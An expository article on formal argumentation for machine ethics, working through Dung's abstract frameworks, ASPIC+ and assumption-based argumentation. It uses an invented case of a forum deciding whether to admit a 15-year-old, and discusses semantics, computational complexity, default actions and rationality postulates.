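# Formal argumentation for ethical principles in software, and its limits with contested values

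## Conflicting principles and the graph of arguments

Formal argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that models reasoning as an exchange of arguments. Someone lists the arguments that bear on a question and records which ones count against which others. A fixed rule then selects the arguments that a reasoner can accept together. Yu, van der Torre and Markovich define it in *Thirteen Challenges in Formal and Computational Argumentation* as a process of representing, managing and "(sometimes) resolving" conflicts. These conflicts may be between beliefs, possible actions, or people who want different things. Researchers have applied the method to law, decision-making and machine ethics, which is the attempt to build software that acts on moral principles.

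Moral principles suit formal argumentation because they conflict. The designers of an online service may want to protect young users and also to serve everyone who needs it, but eventually there will be an applicant for whom those aims conflict. The software must still decide how to handle that applicant. With formal argumentation, the designers can write down the reasons on each side, compute what follows from them, and leave a record that other people can inspect.

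### From a principle to a requirement

A programmer can learn very little from a principle such as "protect minors". Operationalising it means translating it into something a developer can build and a tester can check. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) describe a gap between the high-level principles of international frameworks and concrete, verifiable requirements. They propose a process for closing it, in which a team determines the requirements, validates them, implements them and verifies the result. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for designs that guide a system's behaviour while it runs. There, engineers write their rules as an abstract state machine (a mathematical model of a program's possible states and the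 steps between them), and a separate enforcer program uses that model to keep the system within ethically acceptable states.

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) reports the criticism that writing framework documents has distracted organisations from putting ethics into practice. It finds little evidence that the documents changed how anyone designs AI systems, though the study it cites for this dates from 2019. Part of the difficulty lies in the principles. *Principles2Plan* (2025), which presents a prototype planner for robots, says that interpreting abstract principles in real situations depends on context and is often controversial, so it has a person work with a language model on the rules. "Protect minors" could mean blocking private messages from strangers or turning away everyone under sixteen. A tester can check either requirement, but they would affect a 15-year-old in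 need of help very differently.

### Why principles conflict

Even a well-interpreted principle can conflict with another. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930), the British philosopher W. D. Ross gave an account of such conflicts that closely fits the engineer's problem. In one of his ordinary cases, someone has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose, but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the appointment. Most people think it right to break it, yet they think the promise still counts. Ross called the duty to keep it a *prima facie duty*. An act is a prima facie duty because it is of a certain kind, such as keeping a promise, and it would be a duty outright if it were not also of some other morally significant kind. The duty proper is what one ought actually to do, and it depends on all the kinds to which the act belongs.

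Ross's provisional list covers fidelity to promises, reparation for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) counts all of these as basic except justice and self-improvement. According to the entry, the duty not to harm starts with more weight than the duty to do good, so only a substantial benefit could justify harming someone.

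Two simpler theories would remove these conflicts. Kant held that some duties, including truth-telling, have no exceptions, even for duties such as relieving distress. G. E. Moore held that the only duty is to produce the most good, so every apparent conflict is settled by comparing amounts of good. Ross replied to Moore that if keeping a promise and helping a stranger would produce equal good, the person who made the promise would not hesitate to keep it, and that a theory based only on amounts of good cannot explain why. A convinced follower of Moore will deny this intuition, and Ross admitted that he had no proof of it. A software designer needs to assume less than Ross claimed, only that the system's operator holds several principles and that each applies unless a stronger reason overrides it.

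Ross held that the general principles are certain, but that no further principle leads from them to a verdict on a particular act. He compared reaching that verdict to judging a poem beautiful on the whole after noticing that some of its qualities are beautiful and others are not. In his view, people study the situation as fully as they can and form an opinion about which duty is more pressing. A program that must act on conflicting duties needs a substitute for that opinion.

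### Why ordinary logic fails here

Suppose a programmer writes two principles as rules of classical logic, the logic of mathematical proof:

need → admit

minor ∧ exposed → ¬admit

The support rule admits anyone who needs the service, and the safety rule excludes any minor whom strangers could contact. A 15-year-old applicant may meet the conditions of both. The program then derives both "admit" and "not admit", and in classical logic a contradiction makes every other statement derivable. From "admit", the program can infer "admit or delete every account", because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its sides is. From that statement and "not admit", it can infer "delete every account". The same steps work for any other statement, so the list of derivable actions no longer gives any guidance.

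Classical logic is also monotonic, meaning that a new premise never removes an old conclusion. If the operator reports that the service now blocks messages from strangers, the program still derives "not admit" until someone rewrites the safety rule to include the exception. If some of those messages then get past the block, the exception needs another exception. Judgements about duty proper, by contrast, can change whenever somebody notices a further feature of the situation, and nobody can list all such features beforehand.

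### The forum case

Take an invented example, the forum case. An online peer-support forum receives an application from a 15-year-old, and the software that handles applications must admit or refuse. The operator wants to include people who need the forum and to protect minors. Four arguments are on file:

- A: admit, because the applicant needs the support (inclusion).
- R: refuse, because strangers on the forum may harm a minor (protection).
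- S: the forum blocks private messages to minors, so the danger in R is absent.
- G: the block has failed in tests.

A and R attack each other, since the software cannot both admit and refuse. S attacks R by denying the fact on which R rests, and G does the same to S. The whole dispute fits on one line:

G → S → R ⇄ A

The arrows left out of the graph matter as much as those included. R does not attack S, because the danger strangers pose is not evidence that the block fails. G does not attack A either, because a leaky block, though bad for the applicant, does not reduce the need for support.

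### Dung's framework

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, reduced disputes of this kind to an argumentation framework, which consists of a set of arguments and a relation that records which argument attacks which. The theory leaves out everything else about the arguments, including their wording, the premises and rules inside them, the people who put them forward and their moral importance. The result is a directed graph. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, attribute both the theory's wide use and its limits to this extreme simplification. Someone has to construct the arguments before the theory applies and draw conclusions from the accepted arguments afterwards.

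Dung's guiding idea was the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best". In the paper's opening example, two speakers from countries at war argue over who is blocking negotiations. The first says that talks are impossible because the other's government does not recognise theirs, and the second makes the same charge in return. The first then adds that the other government is terrorist, which would excuse the refusal to recognise it. If the exchange stops there, the first speaker has won. This quarrel has the same graph as the forum case without G. Two arguments attack each other, and a third, which nobody has answered, attacks one of them.

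The theory makes the idea of the last word precise in three steps. Let E stand for any set of arguments.

- E is *conflict-free* if no member of E attacks a member of E.
- E *defends* an argument *a* if, for every argument *b* that attacks *a*, some member of E attacks *b*. (Dung's own phrase is that *a* is acceptable with respect to E.)
- E is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.

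Four arguments make sixteen possible sets, and in the forum case eight of them are conflict-free. Freedom from conflict is too weak a test by itself. The set {S, A} passes it, since the claim that the block works is compatible with the claim that the applicant needs support, but the set is not admissible because neither argument counters G's attack on S. The five admissible sets are the empty set, {A}, {G}, {G, A} and {G, R}. An asymmetry between admission and refusal is hard to see in the drawing. The case for admission, A, can stand alone because it attacks its only attacker, R. The case for refusal, R, depends on the failed tests, G, because S attacks R and only G attacks S.

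Admissible sets include some very timid ones. Dung defined four kinds of extension, which are sets that a reasoner might adopt as a whole position:

- A *complete* extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends.
- The *grounded* extension is the smallest complete extension. Every framework has exactly one.
- A *preferred* extension is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set.
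- A *stable* extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

A semantics is a rule for choosing among sets of arguments. Grounded semantics selects the grounded extension, and preferred semantics selects all the preferred extensions. Dung proved that every framework has at least one preferred extension, that every stable extension is preferred, and that every preferred extension is complete. The grounded extension is a subset of every complete extension.

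### Computing the forum case

The grounded extension is the easiest to find. Write F(E) for the set of all arguments that E defends. Starting from the empty set, one computes F(∅), then F of the result, and so on until nothing changes. In a finite framework the set at which the process stops is the grounded extension. Baroni and colleagues describe the same computation as a procedure for labelling the graph:

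1. Label "in" every argument that no argument attacks.
2. Label "out" every argument that an "in" argument attacks.
3. Label "in" every remaining argument whose attackers are all "out", and return to step 2.
4. When a round produces no new label, label everything that is left "undecided".

Before anyone has tested the block, the forum has only A, R and S on file. Nothing attacks S, so S is in. S attacks R, so R is out. A's only attacker, R, is out, so A is in. The next round changes nothing, so the grounded extension is {S, A} and the software admits the applicant.

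Then the test results arrive and somebody adds G. Nothing attacks G, so G is in, and S, which G attacks, is out. R has two attackers, S and A. S is out, but A has no label yet, because its only attacker is R, which has no label either. The procedure can't label either one before the other, so both end up undecided, and the grounded extension is {G}.

When the graph includes G, preferred semantics gives two extensions, {G, A} and {G, R}. Both accept the test results, but {G, A} supports admission and {G, R} supports refusal. Both are also stable, since each attacks every argument it leaves out.

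| Arguments on file | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|
| A, R | empty | {A} and {R} |
| A, R, S | {S, A} | {S, A} |
| A, R, S, G | {G} | {G, A} and {G, R} |

The case of A and R alone is an old one in the field. Dung's version concerns Richard Nixon, who was presumably a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and presumably not one because he was a Republican. A cautious reasoner who knows only those two facts draws no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist.

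In the table, A goes from undecided to accepted and back to undecided as the file grows. Each new fact added one argument and one arrow, and the conclusion changed without anyone rewriting a rule, which classical logic could not allow. The middle row also shows how a fact can settle a moral conflict. S is the argument that protection does not require refusal on this forum, and it leaves open whether protection matters more than inclusion. Many practical disputes about principles probably end this way, when someone finds out that a feared harm cannot happen.

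G removes that settlement without providing another. The failed tests show that the danger is real, but not whether a danger of this size outweighs a real need. For A and R, the bottom row of the table is the same as the top one. Further facts, such as a repaired block or a count of past incidents, might help again. When no further facts are available, we are left with the question for which Ross thought there was no principle, and Dung's framework does not contain one. One way to continue is to assign a value to each argument and use a ranking of the values to decide which attacks succeed.

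The procedure begins from arguments that nobody has attacked, which is a reason for suspicion when the subject is ethics. Xu and Luo (2026), in *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks*, prove that the grounded extension is non-empty exactly when at least one such argument exists. An argument may lack attackers because it is sound or because nobody has looked for them, so the quality of the verdict is limited by how diligently someone has collected the arguments. In the middle row, the software accepts S, and so admits a 15-year-old, because no test results are on file. An operator who prefers not to test the block would get the same answer.

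The label "out" also covers two different situations. When S is accepted, R is out because its factual premise is false. When someone adopts the extension {G, A}, R is out even though its premise is true, because the person has sided with A. Ross would distinguish these cases, since an overridden duty still counts, while a duty whose ground is missing never arose. An operator who admits the applicant despite a real danger presumably has a duty to take extra care, such as moderating more closely. The labels don't represent this remaining duty, so a designer who wants the software to act on it must record it separately.

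### Choosing a semantics

Once all four arguments are in the graph, the verdict depends on which semantics the designer applies. Grounded semantics leaves the application undecided. Baroni and colleagues describe the corresponding result for two arguments that attack each other as an explicit abstention from decision. Preferred semantics yields two extensions, so the designer needs a further rule to turn them into a decision. Under *sceptical* acceptance, an argument must belong to every extension, and only G does. Under *credulous* acceptance, one extension is enough, so both A and R are acceptable.

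None of these is a neutral technical setting. A credulous reading treats both admission and refusal as defensible and lets the software do either. Some people would find this a fair description of a hard case, in which reasonable moderators might go either way. But the software still has to pick, and a program that stops at the first preferred extension it finds will admit or refuse according to the order in which it searches. A software update might change that order and give a second applicant in identical circumstances the opposite answer, which would be hard to defend to a parent.

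The cautious reading is also defensible, because it commits the software only to what every complete position contains. Baroni and colleagues explain that in the grounded extension every chain of defence must lead back to an unattacked argument. A's only defence against R is A itself, which does not count. This standard is attractive for belief but less obviously so for action, because caution about what to accept can lead to reckless action.

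Adding two arguments to the forum case shows this. N is the argument that nobody has a stake in the application, so staff can close the file unread. M is the argument that a human moderator should read the file. N attacks M, and both A and R attack N, because somebody has a stake whether the applicant needs help or faces danger. In every preferred extension, whether it contains A or R, N is out and M is in, so everyone who takes a side agrees that a moderator should read the file. In the grounded labelling, however, A and R are undecided, so N and M are undecided too. Grounded semantics is the most cautious semantics, yet it does not accept M, even though having a moderator read the file is the safest step available. Logicians call this pattern floating acceptance and have long used it to distinguish grounded from sceptical preferred reasoning. In a moral setting, it gives a decent reason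 to prefer sceptical preferred reasoning, at least where the contending positions share a practical recommendation.

Stable semantics carries a more serious risk, because it requires every argument to be either in the set or attacked by it, and some graphs cannot meet that requirement. Three arguments that attack one another in a ring are enough to leave a framework with no stable extension. Dung denied that this is a sign of error in the graph, and gave the example of three people who love one another in a circle, for whom no stable arrangement of couples exists. But it causes a problem for sceptical acceptance, which requires an argument to belong to every stable extension. Dvořák and Dunne, in *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity*, note that if there are no stable extensions, every argument meets this condition trivially. If the forum file also contains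 a ring of three arguments about the moderators' rota, unconnected to anything else, the software will accept both A and R, just as a contradiction in classical logic entails every statement. The remedy that Dvořák and Dunne mention is to require in addition that at least one extension exists.

Yu and colleagues point to psychological studies of which semantics best predicts how people evaluate arguments. The results are relevant to whether users will find a system's reasoning natural, but they would not show whether a forum should admit or refuse when its reasons are balanced.

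A moral judgement can enter even earlier, when someone draws the arrows. Somebody who believes that the safety of minors always comes first may draw an attack from R to A and omit the one from A to R. With G on file, the labelling is then G in, S out, R in and A out under every semantics, so the software refuses. The missing arrow decided this verdict, although it looks like the output of a computation. A reviewer of such a system should therefore find out, for each one-way attack between two principles, who judged that the other side had no reply.

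### What it costs to compute acceptance

Designers also consider speed when they choose a semantics. Dvořák and Dunne collect the results for finite frameworks on how hard it is, in the worst case, to decide whether a given argument belongs to at least one extension or to all of them.

| Semantics | In at least one extension? | In every extension? |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | P-complete | P-complete |
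| Complete | NP-complete | P-complete |
| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Π₂ᴾ-complete |

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input, which is the usual standard for efficiency. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, whether or not it can quickly find one, and in coNP if the same holds for a proposed counterexample. Π₂ᴾ lies one level higher, where even checking a proposed counterexample is hard. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. Almost all complexity theorists believe that these classes differ. If they do, then in the worst case every problem below the top row of the table, except sceptical acceptance under complete semantics, takes time that grows faster than any polynomial.

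Grounded acceptance can be decided in polynomial time because the labelling procedure never backtracks. Every round but the last adds at least one label, so the procedure ends after at most about *n* rounds for *n* arguments, and each round takes polynomial time. Sceptical acceptance under complete semantics requires the same computation, since the grounded extension is the intersection of all complete extensions.

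A program may have to search to decide credulous acceptance under preferred semantics. The proof of hardness starts from a problem in propositional logic, whether some assignment of true and false makes a given formula true, and translates it into a graph. Each variable becomes a pair of arguments, "true" and "false", that attack each other. Each clause of the formula becomes an argument that the clause fails, and any choice of "true" or "false" that would satisfy the clause attacks that argument. All the clause arguments attack a final argument for the whole formula, which belongs to a preferred extension exactly when the formula has a solution. The construction is built from mutual attacks like the one between A and R. Every unresolved pair doubles the number of positions, so twenty independent dilemmas give 2²⁰ preferred extensions, more than a million. Sceptical acceptance is harder still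 because a program that proposes an extension without the argument must also show that no larger admissible set contains that extension.

Some special cases take less computation. If a graph has no cycles, all the semantics described here give the same single extension, and the labelling procedure finds it. This helps little in ethics, since two principles that recommend incompatible actions normally attack each other and so form a cycle. Before G is added, the forum case has a single extension despite its cycle, but only because S attacks an argument in the cycle.

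Xu and Luo study frameworks with infinitely many arguments, in which a program can list the finitely many attackers of each one. If an argument is accepted under grounded semantics, a computer can confirm this in finite time, but it cannot always confirm that an argument is not accepted. For credulous acceptance under preferred semantics, it can always confirm that an argument is not accepted, but not always that it is. A system that can generate objections indefinitely would therefore need a cut-off, and the stopping point would affect what it accepts.

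None of this is a serious obstacle for a file with four arguments, or forty, but it begins to matter in systems that assemble large graphs automatically and must answer within a fraction of a second. Engineers of such systems have a good practical reason to choose grounded semantics for its speed, but the system will then abstain whenever principles conflict and no fact decides between them.

### The default action

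Abstention is a coherent result for a reasoner who only wants to know what to believe, but the forum software has to do something with the application in its queue. It accepts that the block has failed and has no verdict on admission, so the outcome depends on its default action, which is what it does when its arguments yield no verdict. The default may be to refuse, admit, or pass the file to a moderator. If no default is coded, the application stays pending, which is a refusal for as long as it lasts.

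Someone has to choose the default, and nothing in the framework guides the choice. Yet the default decides the cases that motivated the framework, those in which principles conflict and the available facts do not help. If the operator sets the default to "refuse", protection wins every tie, and the effect on applicants is the same as if the operator had ranked protection above inclusion, except that the ranking does not appear in the graph. If the default is "admit", inclusion wins every tie, again without a visible ranking.

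Ross wrote that when there is something to be said both for and against an act, "whether we do it or not, we are taking a moral risk". Ross's ranking of not harming above doing good does not clearly make refusal the forum's default, because strangers would do the harm and the operator would only have failed to prevent it. Whether that failure falls under the strict duty not to injure or the weaker duty to do good is itself open to argument. An operator might instead argue for refusal on grounds of reversibility, because an applicant can reapply after being refused but cannot undo harm. However, a teenager who asks for help and is turned away may not ask again.

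Yu and colleagues list suspending a decision, so that more information can emerge, among the ways to handle a moral conflict. For the forum, that could mean a further test of the block, and a good result would return the applicant to the position in the middle row of the table. But in their own example, a robot comes upon two cars in a river, with a man in one and a child in the other, and cannot save everyone. If it delays, both could die. Suspension is a reasonable default only where delay does little harm and somebody is actually looking for the missing fact.

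The operator can also add the default to the graph. Let D be the argument that the forum should refuse while a child's safety is in doubt, and let D attack A. If A does not attack D in return, then with G on file D is in, A is out, and R is in because both its attackers are out. The software refuses, and the reason is recorded. S must also attack D. Otherwise the software would keep turning the applicant away even when the block works, because nothing else in the graph shows that the doubt has gone. With that attack in place, the forum admits the applicant while the block holds and refuses once it fails. Adding D lets objectors see the choice, though it doesn't make D correct. Anyone who thinks that a young person's need for support is an answer to D can add an attack from A to D, which returns the case to deadlock.

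## Building arguments from principles, facts and rules

In the graph of the forum case, a person wrote the four arguments as sentences and drew the attacks by hand, so anyone who doubts an attack can only ask that person to justify it. In structured argumentation, the designer supplies facts, rules and principles in a formal language, and a program combines them into arguments and works out from their content which ones attack which. A principle such as "protect minors" is one part of an argument for an action, so the designer first needs a pattern for such arguments.

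### A scheme for arguments about action

Reasoning about what to do is looser than proof. In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon discuss the philosopher Anthony Kenny's example of a traveller who has to be in London at 4.15, sees that the 2.30 train would get there in time, and decides to catch it. Both premises can be true and the decision still poor, because there may be a safer train or a better use of the afternoon. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton treated patterns like this as argumentation schemes, in which the conclusion stands if the premises hold, but only until someone raises a "critical question" that has no satisfactory answer.

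Walton's schemes for practical reasoning link an action to a goal. Atkinson and Bench-Capon object that when a critic proposes another way to reach the same goal, the goal gives no reason to prefer either way. Their own scheme adds a value, which explains why anyone wants the goal. It has five parts, and argument A of the forum case fills them like this:

- *In these circumstances:* a 15-year-old who needs support has applied to the forum,
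- *we should perform this action:* admit the applicant,
- *to reach these new circumstances:* the applicant can read and post,
- *which will realise this goal:* the applicant gets support from people with similar problems,
- *which will promote this value:* inclusion.

The original sentence, "admit, because the applicant needs the support", left most of this unstated. Now someone can object to each part separately. Atkinson and Bench-Capon list seventeen critical questions, which fall into four groups according to what they dispute.

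| In dispute | Critical questions | A possible objection to A |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Are the circumstances true? Are they possible? Is the action possible? | The applicant is an adult posing as a teenager. |
| Consequences | Does the action have the stated consequences? Do they bring about the goal? Are the consequences possible? Is the goal? Could other people's actions lead somewhere else? | Members rarely answer newcomers. |
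| Value | Does the goal promote the value? Is the value legitimate? Does the action have a side effect that demotes this value? Or a different value? Does the action promote some other value? | Admission exposes a minor to strangers, which demotes protection. |
| Alternatives | Is there another way to the same consequences? To the same goal? To the same value? Does the action preclude one that would promote another value? | A forum for teenagers would give the same support with less danger. |

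Argument R is the objection in the "value" row. The objection about alternatives has no counterpart in the original graph, where the only choices are to admit or refuse. The scheme's main practical benefit is that its critical questions give a designer a list of places to look for missing attackers.

A program can apply the scheme to a diagram of possible states of the world. Each arrow between states represents a joint action, which is what everyone involved does at the same time. The designer marks each arrow as promoting, demoting or not affecting each value. An arrow from the present state yields an argument for the action if it promotes inclusion, and an objection if it demotes protection. Admitting the applicant corresponds to several arrows, because the next state also depends on whether a stranger sends a message and whether a moderator notices.

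The translation into a diagram reduces the critical question of whether a value is legitimate to whether it belongs to the model's set of values. If a marketing manager adds "growth in membership" to that set, the value passes the test as a ground for admitting a child. Atkinson and Bench-Capon regard choosing the values as part of formulating the problem, so the program cannot examine that choice.

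Labelling an action with the value it promotes also takes judgement. Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *Rules are Made to be Broken*, use the fable in which an ant refuses food to a grasshopper who sang all summer. The refusal may be labelled as promoting the ant's pleasure, or as promoting justice, since the grasshopper knew that winter was coming. Giving the food may count as mercy, or as justice if the food is payment for singing that entertained the ant. A forum's refusal could likewise be labelled "protection of minors" or "protection of the operator from complaints". The action and its results would be the same, but few people would give the two values equal weight.

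### Arguments as trees of rules

The scheme guides a person drafting arguments. For a program to build and compare them, the designer must also state which elements are open to attack. The designer can do this in ASPIC+, a widely used framework for structured argumentation. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (Modgil and Prakken, 2018) sets out a version in which the designer sorts the starting statements into *axioms*, which are certain and cannot be attacked, and *ordinary premises*, which are uncertain and can be attacked. There are also two kinds of rules. Anyone who accepts the conditions of a *strict* rule, written with →, must always accept its conclusion. With a *defeasible* rule, written with ⇒, they must accept the conclusion unless there is good reason not to.

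Here is one way to encode the forum case:

- Axioms: minor, block, failed
- Ordinary premises: need, exposed
- d1: need ⇒ admit
- d2: minor, exposed ⇒ ¬admit
- d3: block ⇒ shielded
- d4: failed ⇒ ¬d3

"Block" means that the forum has switched on its block on private messages to minors, "failed" means that the block has failed in tests, and "shielded" means that strangers cannot reach the applicant. The labels d1 to d4 name the rules so that arguments can refer to them, and "¬d3" means that d3 does not apply.

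The program builds arguments from the bottom up. Each starting statement is a small argument by itself, and applying a rule to the conclusions of existing arguments makes a larger one. The result is a tree with premises at the bottom and a conclusion at the top. The encoding gives nine arguments, namely the five starting statements plus A (built with d1), R (d2), S (d3) and G (d4). An argument attacks another if its final conclusion conflicts with a fallible part of the other, and the kind of attack depends on the part:

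- *Undermining* targets an ordinary premise. S concludes "shielded", which conflicts with R's premise "exposed".
- *Rebutting* targets the conclusion of a defeasible rule. A concludes "admit" and R concludes "not admit", so each rebuts the other.
- *Undercutting* targets the application of a defeasible rule. G concludes that d3 does not apply, and S depends on d3.

The program therefore reproduces the earlier graph among A, R, S and G, which is G → S → R ⇄ A. The first two rules caused the contradiction in classical logic, but because they are now defeasible, they yield two competing arguments instead.

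Undercutting is the least familiar of the three attacks. In the philosopher John Pollock's standard example, an object that looks red is usually red, but not when a red light is shining on it. The light removes the reason for thinking the object red, without being evidence that it is some other colour. In the same way, the failed tests show that an active block is a poor reason to think the applicant safe, without showing that a stranger will reach them.

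The designer could have encoded G as "failed ⇒ ¬shielded" instead. G and S would then rebut each other, and the grounded extension would contain neither, whereas with the undercut it contains G. The one-way attack from S to R is also a design choice. If "shielded" and "exposed" contradict each other symmetrically, the bare premise "exposed" attacks S in return. Without the test results, grounded semantics would then leave the application undecided, although the hand-drawn graph led to admission. To keep the attack one-way, the designer declares "shielded" a *contrary* of "exposed" and not the reverse. "Exposed" then works as a presumption, which stands until someone produces an argument against it. An operator who thinks a presumption of danger to a child should be harder to overturn has reason to choose the symmetric version.

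Modgil and Prakken distinguish attacks from defeats. An undercut always succeeds as a defeat. A rebuttal between contradictory conclusions succeeds unless the target is preferred to the attacker, so ranking the arguments, for instance by the values they serve, can settle the conflict between A and R. Since an argument may contain many rules, the designer must also say which of them count in the comparison. The *last-link* principle counts only the last defeasible rules in each argument, while the *weakest-link* principle counts all the defeasible rules. The choice matters for moral arguments, which often start from factual guesses and end with a moral rule. Suppose that R inferred "exposed" from a rough rule about what usually happens on forums. The roughness of that rule could make R lose to A under weakest link, whereas last link would compare only the two moral rules, however doubtful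 the facts.

*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) uses ASPIC+ with the last-link principle. In its example, a home assistant has information that one household member secretly smoked a cigarette, and must decide whether to tell another, perhaps the smoker's partner. A privacy rule supports silence, and an autonomy rule supports disclosure because the partner could then make better-informed choices. A further rule, an undercutter, states that the privacy rule does not apply if the smoker has consented. The privacy reason is stronger in the example, so the assistant keeps the secret.

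They treat the moral reasons as ordinary premises and recommend treating the facts, including whether the smoker consented, as axioms. This separates moral disagreement from factual disagreement and makes the graph easier to read, but neither person can then challenge the record of consent within the argument. In the forum case, a designer who followed the recommendation would have to settle the factual arguments S and G beforehand.

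### Principles as assumptions

Assumption-based argumentation has a simpler design. Its rules cannot be attacked, so anything open to dispute must be written as an *assumption*. The designer gives each assumption a contrary. An argument is a deduction from a set of assumptions, and it attacks another argument if its conclusion is the contrary of an assumption the other relies on.

Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, make the ethical principles themselves the assumptions. Their example is a care robot whose patient refuses medication and would be at high risk without it. The assumptions are "respect autonomy" and "act beneficently". Beneficence together with the high risk supports giving the medication, and autonomy together with the refusal supports not giving it. Two more rules create the conflict.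 Giving medication to someone who refuses it yields the contrary of respecting autonomy, and withholding it from someone at high risk yields the contrary of acting beneficently. The framework has two stable extensions, one for each principle. If the patient does not refuse, there is a single extension that contains both principles, and the robot gives the medication. (They also attach numerical weights to the facts, which can favour one side.)

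The forum case fits the same pattern, with these rules:

- need, include → admit
- minor, exposed, protect → refuse
- refuse, need → breach of inclusion
- admit, minor, exposed → breach of protection
- block, reliable → shielded

"Need", "minor" and "block" are fixed facts. "Include", "protect", "exposed" and "reliable" are assumptions, and their contraries are, in order, "breach of inclusion", "breach of protection", "shielded" and "failed". Before the tests, nothing attacks "reliable", so the program derives "shielded" and rejects "exposed". Both breaches depend on "exposed", so the program keeps both principles and admits the applicant. Once "failed" is added as a fact, "reliable" is defeated and "exposed" is accepted. The two principles now attack each other, and preferred semantics again gives one extension for admission and one for refusal.

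Before the tests, the output shows that the operator can honour both principles, which a graph of competing verdicts shows less directly. The output after the tests needs careful reading, because the extension that supports admission rejects "protect", although an overridden duty still counts. It is safer to read "protect" as "protection prevails in this case", and a designer who expects others to read the output should probably name the assumption that way.

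Modgil and Prakken report that ASPIC+ can reproduce assumption-based argumentation. The two therefore differ more in what a designer must do to leave something open to dispute than in what they can express.

| What someone disputes | In ASPIC+ | In assumption-based argumentation |
|---|---|---|
| An uncertain fact | Undermine the ordinary premise | Derive the contrary, if the fact is an assumption |
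| Whether a rule of thumb applies in this case | Undercut the rule | Attack an assumption that the designer has added to the rule's conditions |
| The conclusion of a rule of thumb | Rebut it | Attack an assumption behind it |
| A principle | Undermine, rebut or undercut, depending on whether it is a premise or a defeasible rule | Derive the contrary of the assumption |
| The conclusion of a strict rule | Attack something fallible beneath it | Attack an assumption behind it |
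| A strict rule or a fixed fact | No attack is possible | No attack is possible |

ASPIC+ leaves every defeasible rule open to rebuttal. In assumption-based argumentation, a rule has exceptions only where the designer thought to include an assumption such as "reliable", so a hurried designer will tend to leave less open to challenge. But a reviewer can find everything that can be contested in the list of assumptions.

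### When accepted arguments contradict each other

Building arguments from rules creates a problem that cannot arise in a bare graph. Suppose that the forum offers different kinds of membership, and that the designer encodes them in ASPIC+ like this:

- need ⇒ full
- minor ⇒ supervised
- full → unreviewed
- supervised → ¬unreviewed

Applicants in need should have full membership, and minors should have supervised membership. Under the strict rules that define these terms, a full member's posts appear without review and a supervised member's do not. For a 15-year-old in need, the program builds an argument for "full" and another for "supervised", and accepts both because nothing attacks either. It also accepts "unreviewed" and "not unreviewed", because ASPIC+ does not allow arguments to rebut the conclusions of strict rules. Each argument looks sound by itself, but together they require the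 forum to publish a post immediately and to hold it for review.

Caminada and Amgoud (2005), in *An Axiomatic Account of Formal Argumentation*, found this fault in several existing systems. In their example, John wears what looks like a wedding ring and so is presumably married, but often stays out late with friends and so is presumably a bachelor, and the systems conclude that John is both. They proposed *rationality postulates*, conditions that the output of any argumentation system should meet. Caminada (2017), in *Rationality Postulates*, states three of them:

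- *Direct consistency*: the accepted conclusions never include both a statement and its negation.
- *Closure*: the accepted conclusions include everything that follows from them by strict rules.
- *Indirect consistency*: no contradiction appears when someone draws all the strict consequences of the accepted conclusions.

The membership example violates direct and indirect consistency. Letting the two strict conclusions rebut each other would not fix this, because grounded semantics would then accept "full" and "supervised" but neither of their consequences. That violates closure, and a member of staff who drew the consequences would reach the same contradiction.

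In ASPIC+, the designer can fix this by adding the *transposed* versions of the strict rules. If full membership always means unreviewed posts, then a member whose posts are reviewed cannot have full membership. The designer therefore adds "¬unreviewed → ¬full" and, likewise, "unreviewed → ¬supervised". If a rule has several conditions, each transposed version infers the negation of one condition from the negated conclusion and the other conditions. The program can now extend the argument for "supervised" through "not unreviewed" to "not full", which rebuts the argument for "full". It can extend the argument for "full" in the same way to rebut the one for "supervised". Grounded semantics accepts neither kind of membership, and preferred semantics gives two extensions, each consistent. The conflict now appears in the graph, where somebody can address it. Modgil and Prakken prove that every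 complete extension in ASPIC+ satisfies all three postulates if the strict rules include their transpositions, the axioms are consistent, and the contraries and preferences meet some further conditions.

The proof depends partly on the ban on rebutting strict conclusions. Caminada shows why with an example of three friends who each want to ride a tandem. Under the strict rules, if any two are on it, the third is not. With the ban, preferred semantics gives three extensions, each with two riders. Without it, there is a fourth with all three on the tandem, because each friend's claim to a seat can rebut, in return, the argument that the seats are full.

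The ban also makes some reasonable objections harder to express. In another of Caminada's examples, John says that Bob will attend two conferences, and Mary replies that Bob's budget covers only one trip. The conclusion that Bob will attend both follows by a strict rule from the separate claims that he will attend each, so Mary can't rebut it. She must instead claim that Bob will miss a particular conference, even though she doesn't know which. This matters more when people argue through the system than when a single program generates every argument, because the program will construct both versions. A parent, for example, may see that the forum cannot keep all its promises to young members but have no view on which one it should break.

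Assumption-based argumentation meets the closure requirement almost automatically, because a conclusion can be attacked only through the assumptions behind it. A set that defends its assumptions therefore defends everything that follows from them. Whether those conclusions are consistent depends on the contraries. If Baldi and colleagues had left out the two rules that create the conflict, nothing would attack either principle, and the robot would have accepted arguments both for giving the medication and for not giving it. Nothing else in the formalism marks the two actions as incompatible.

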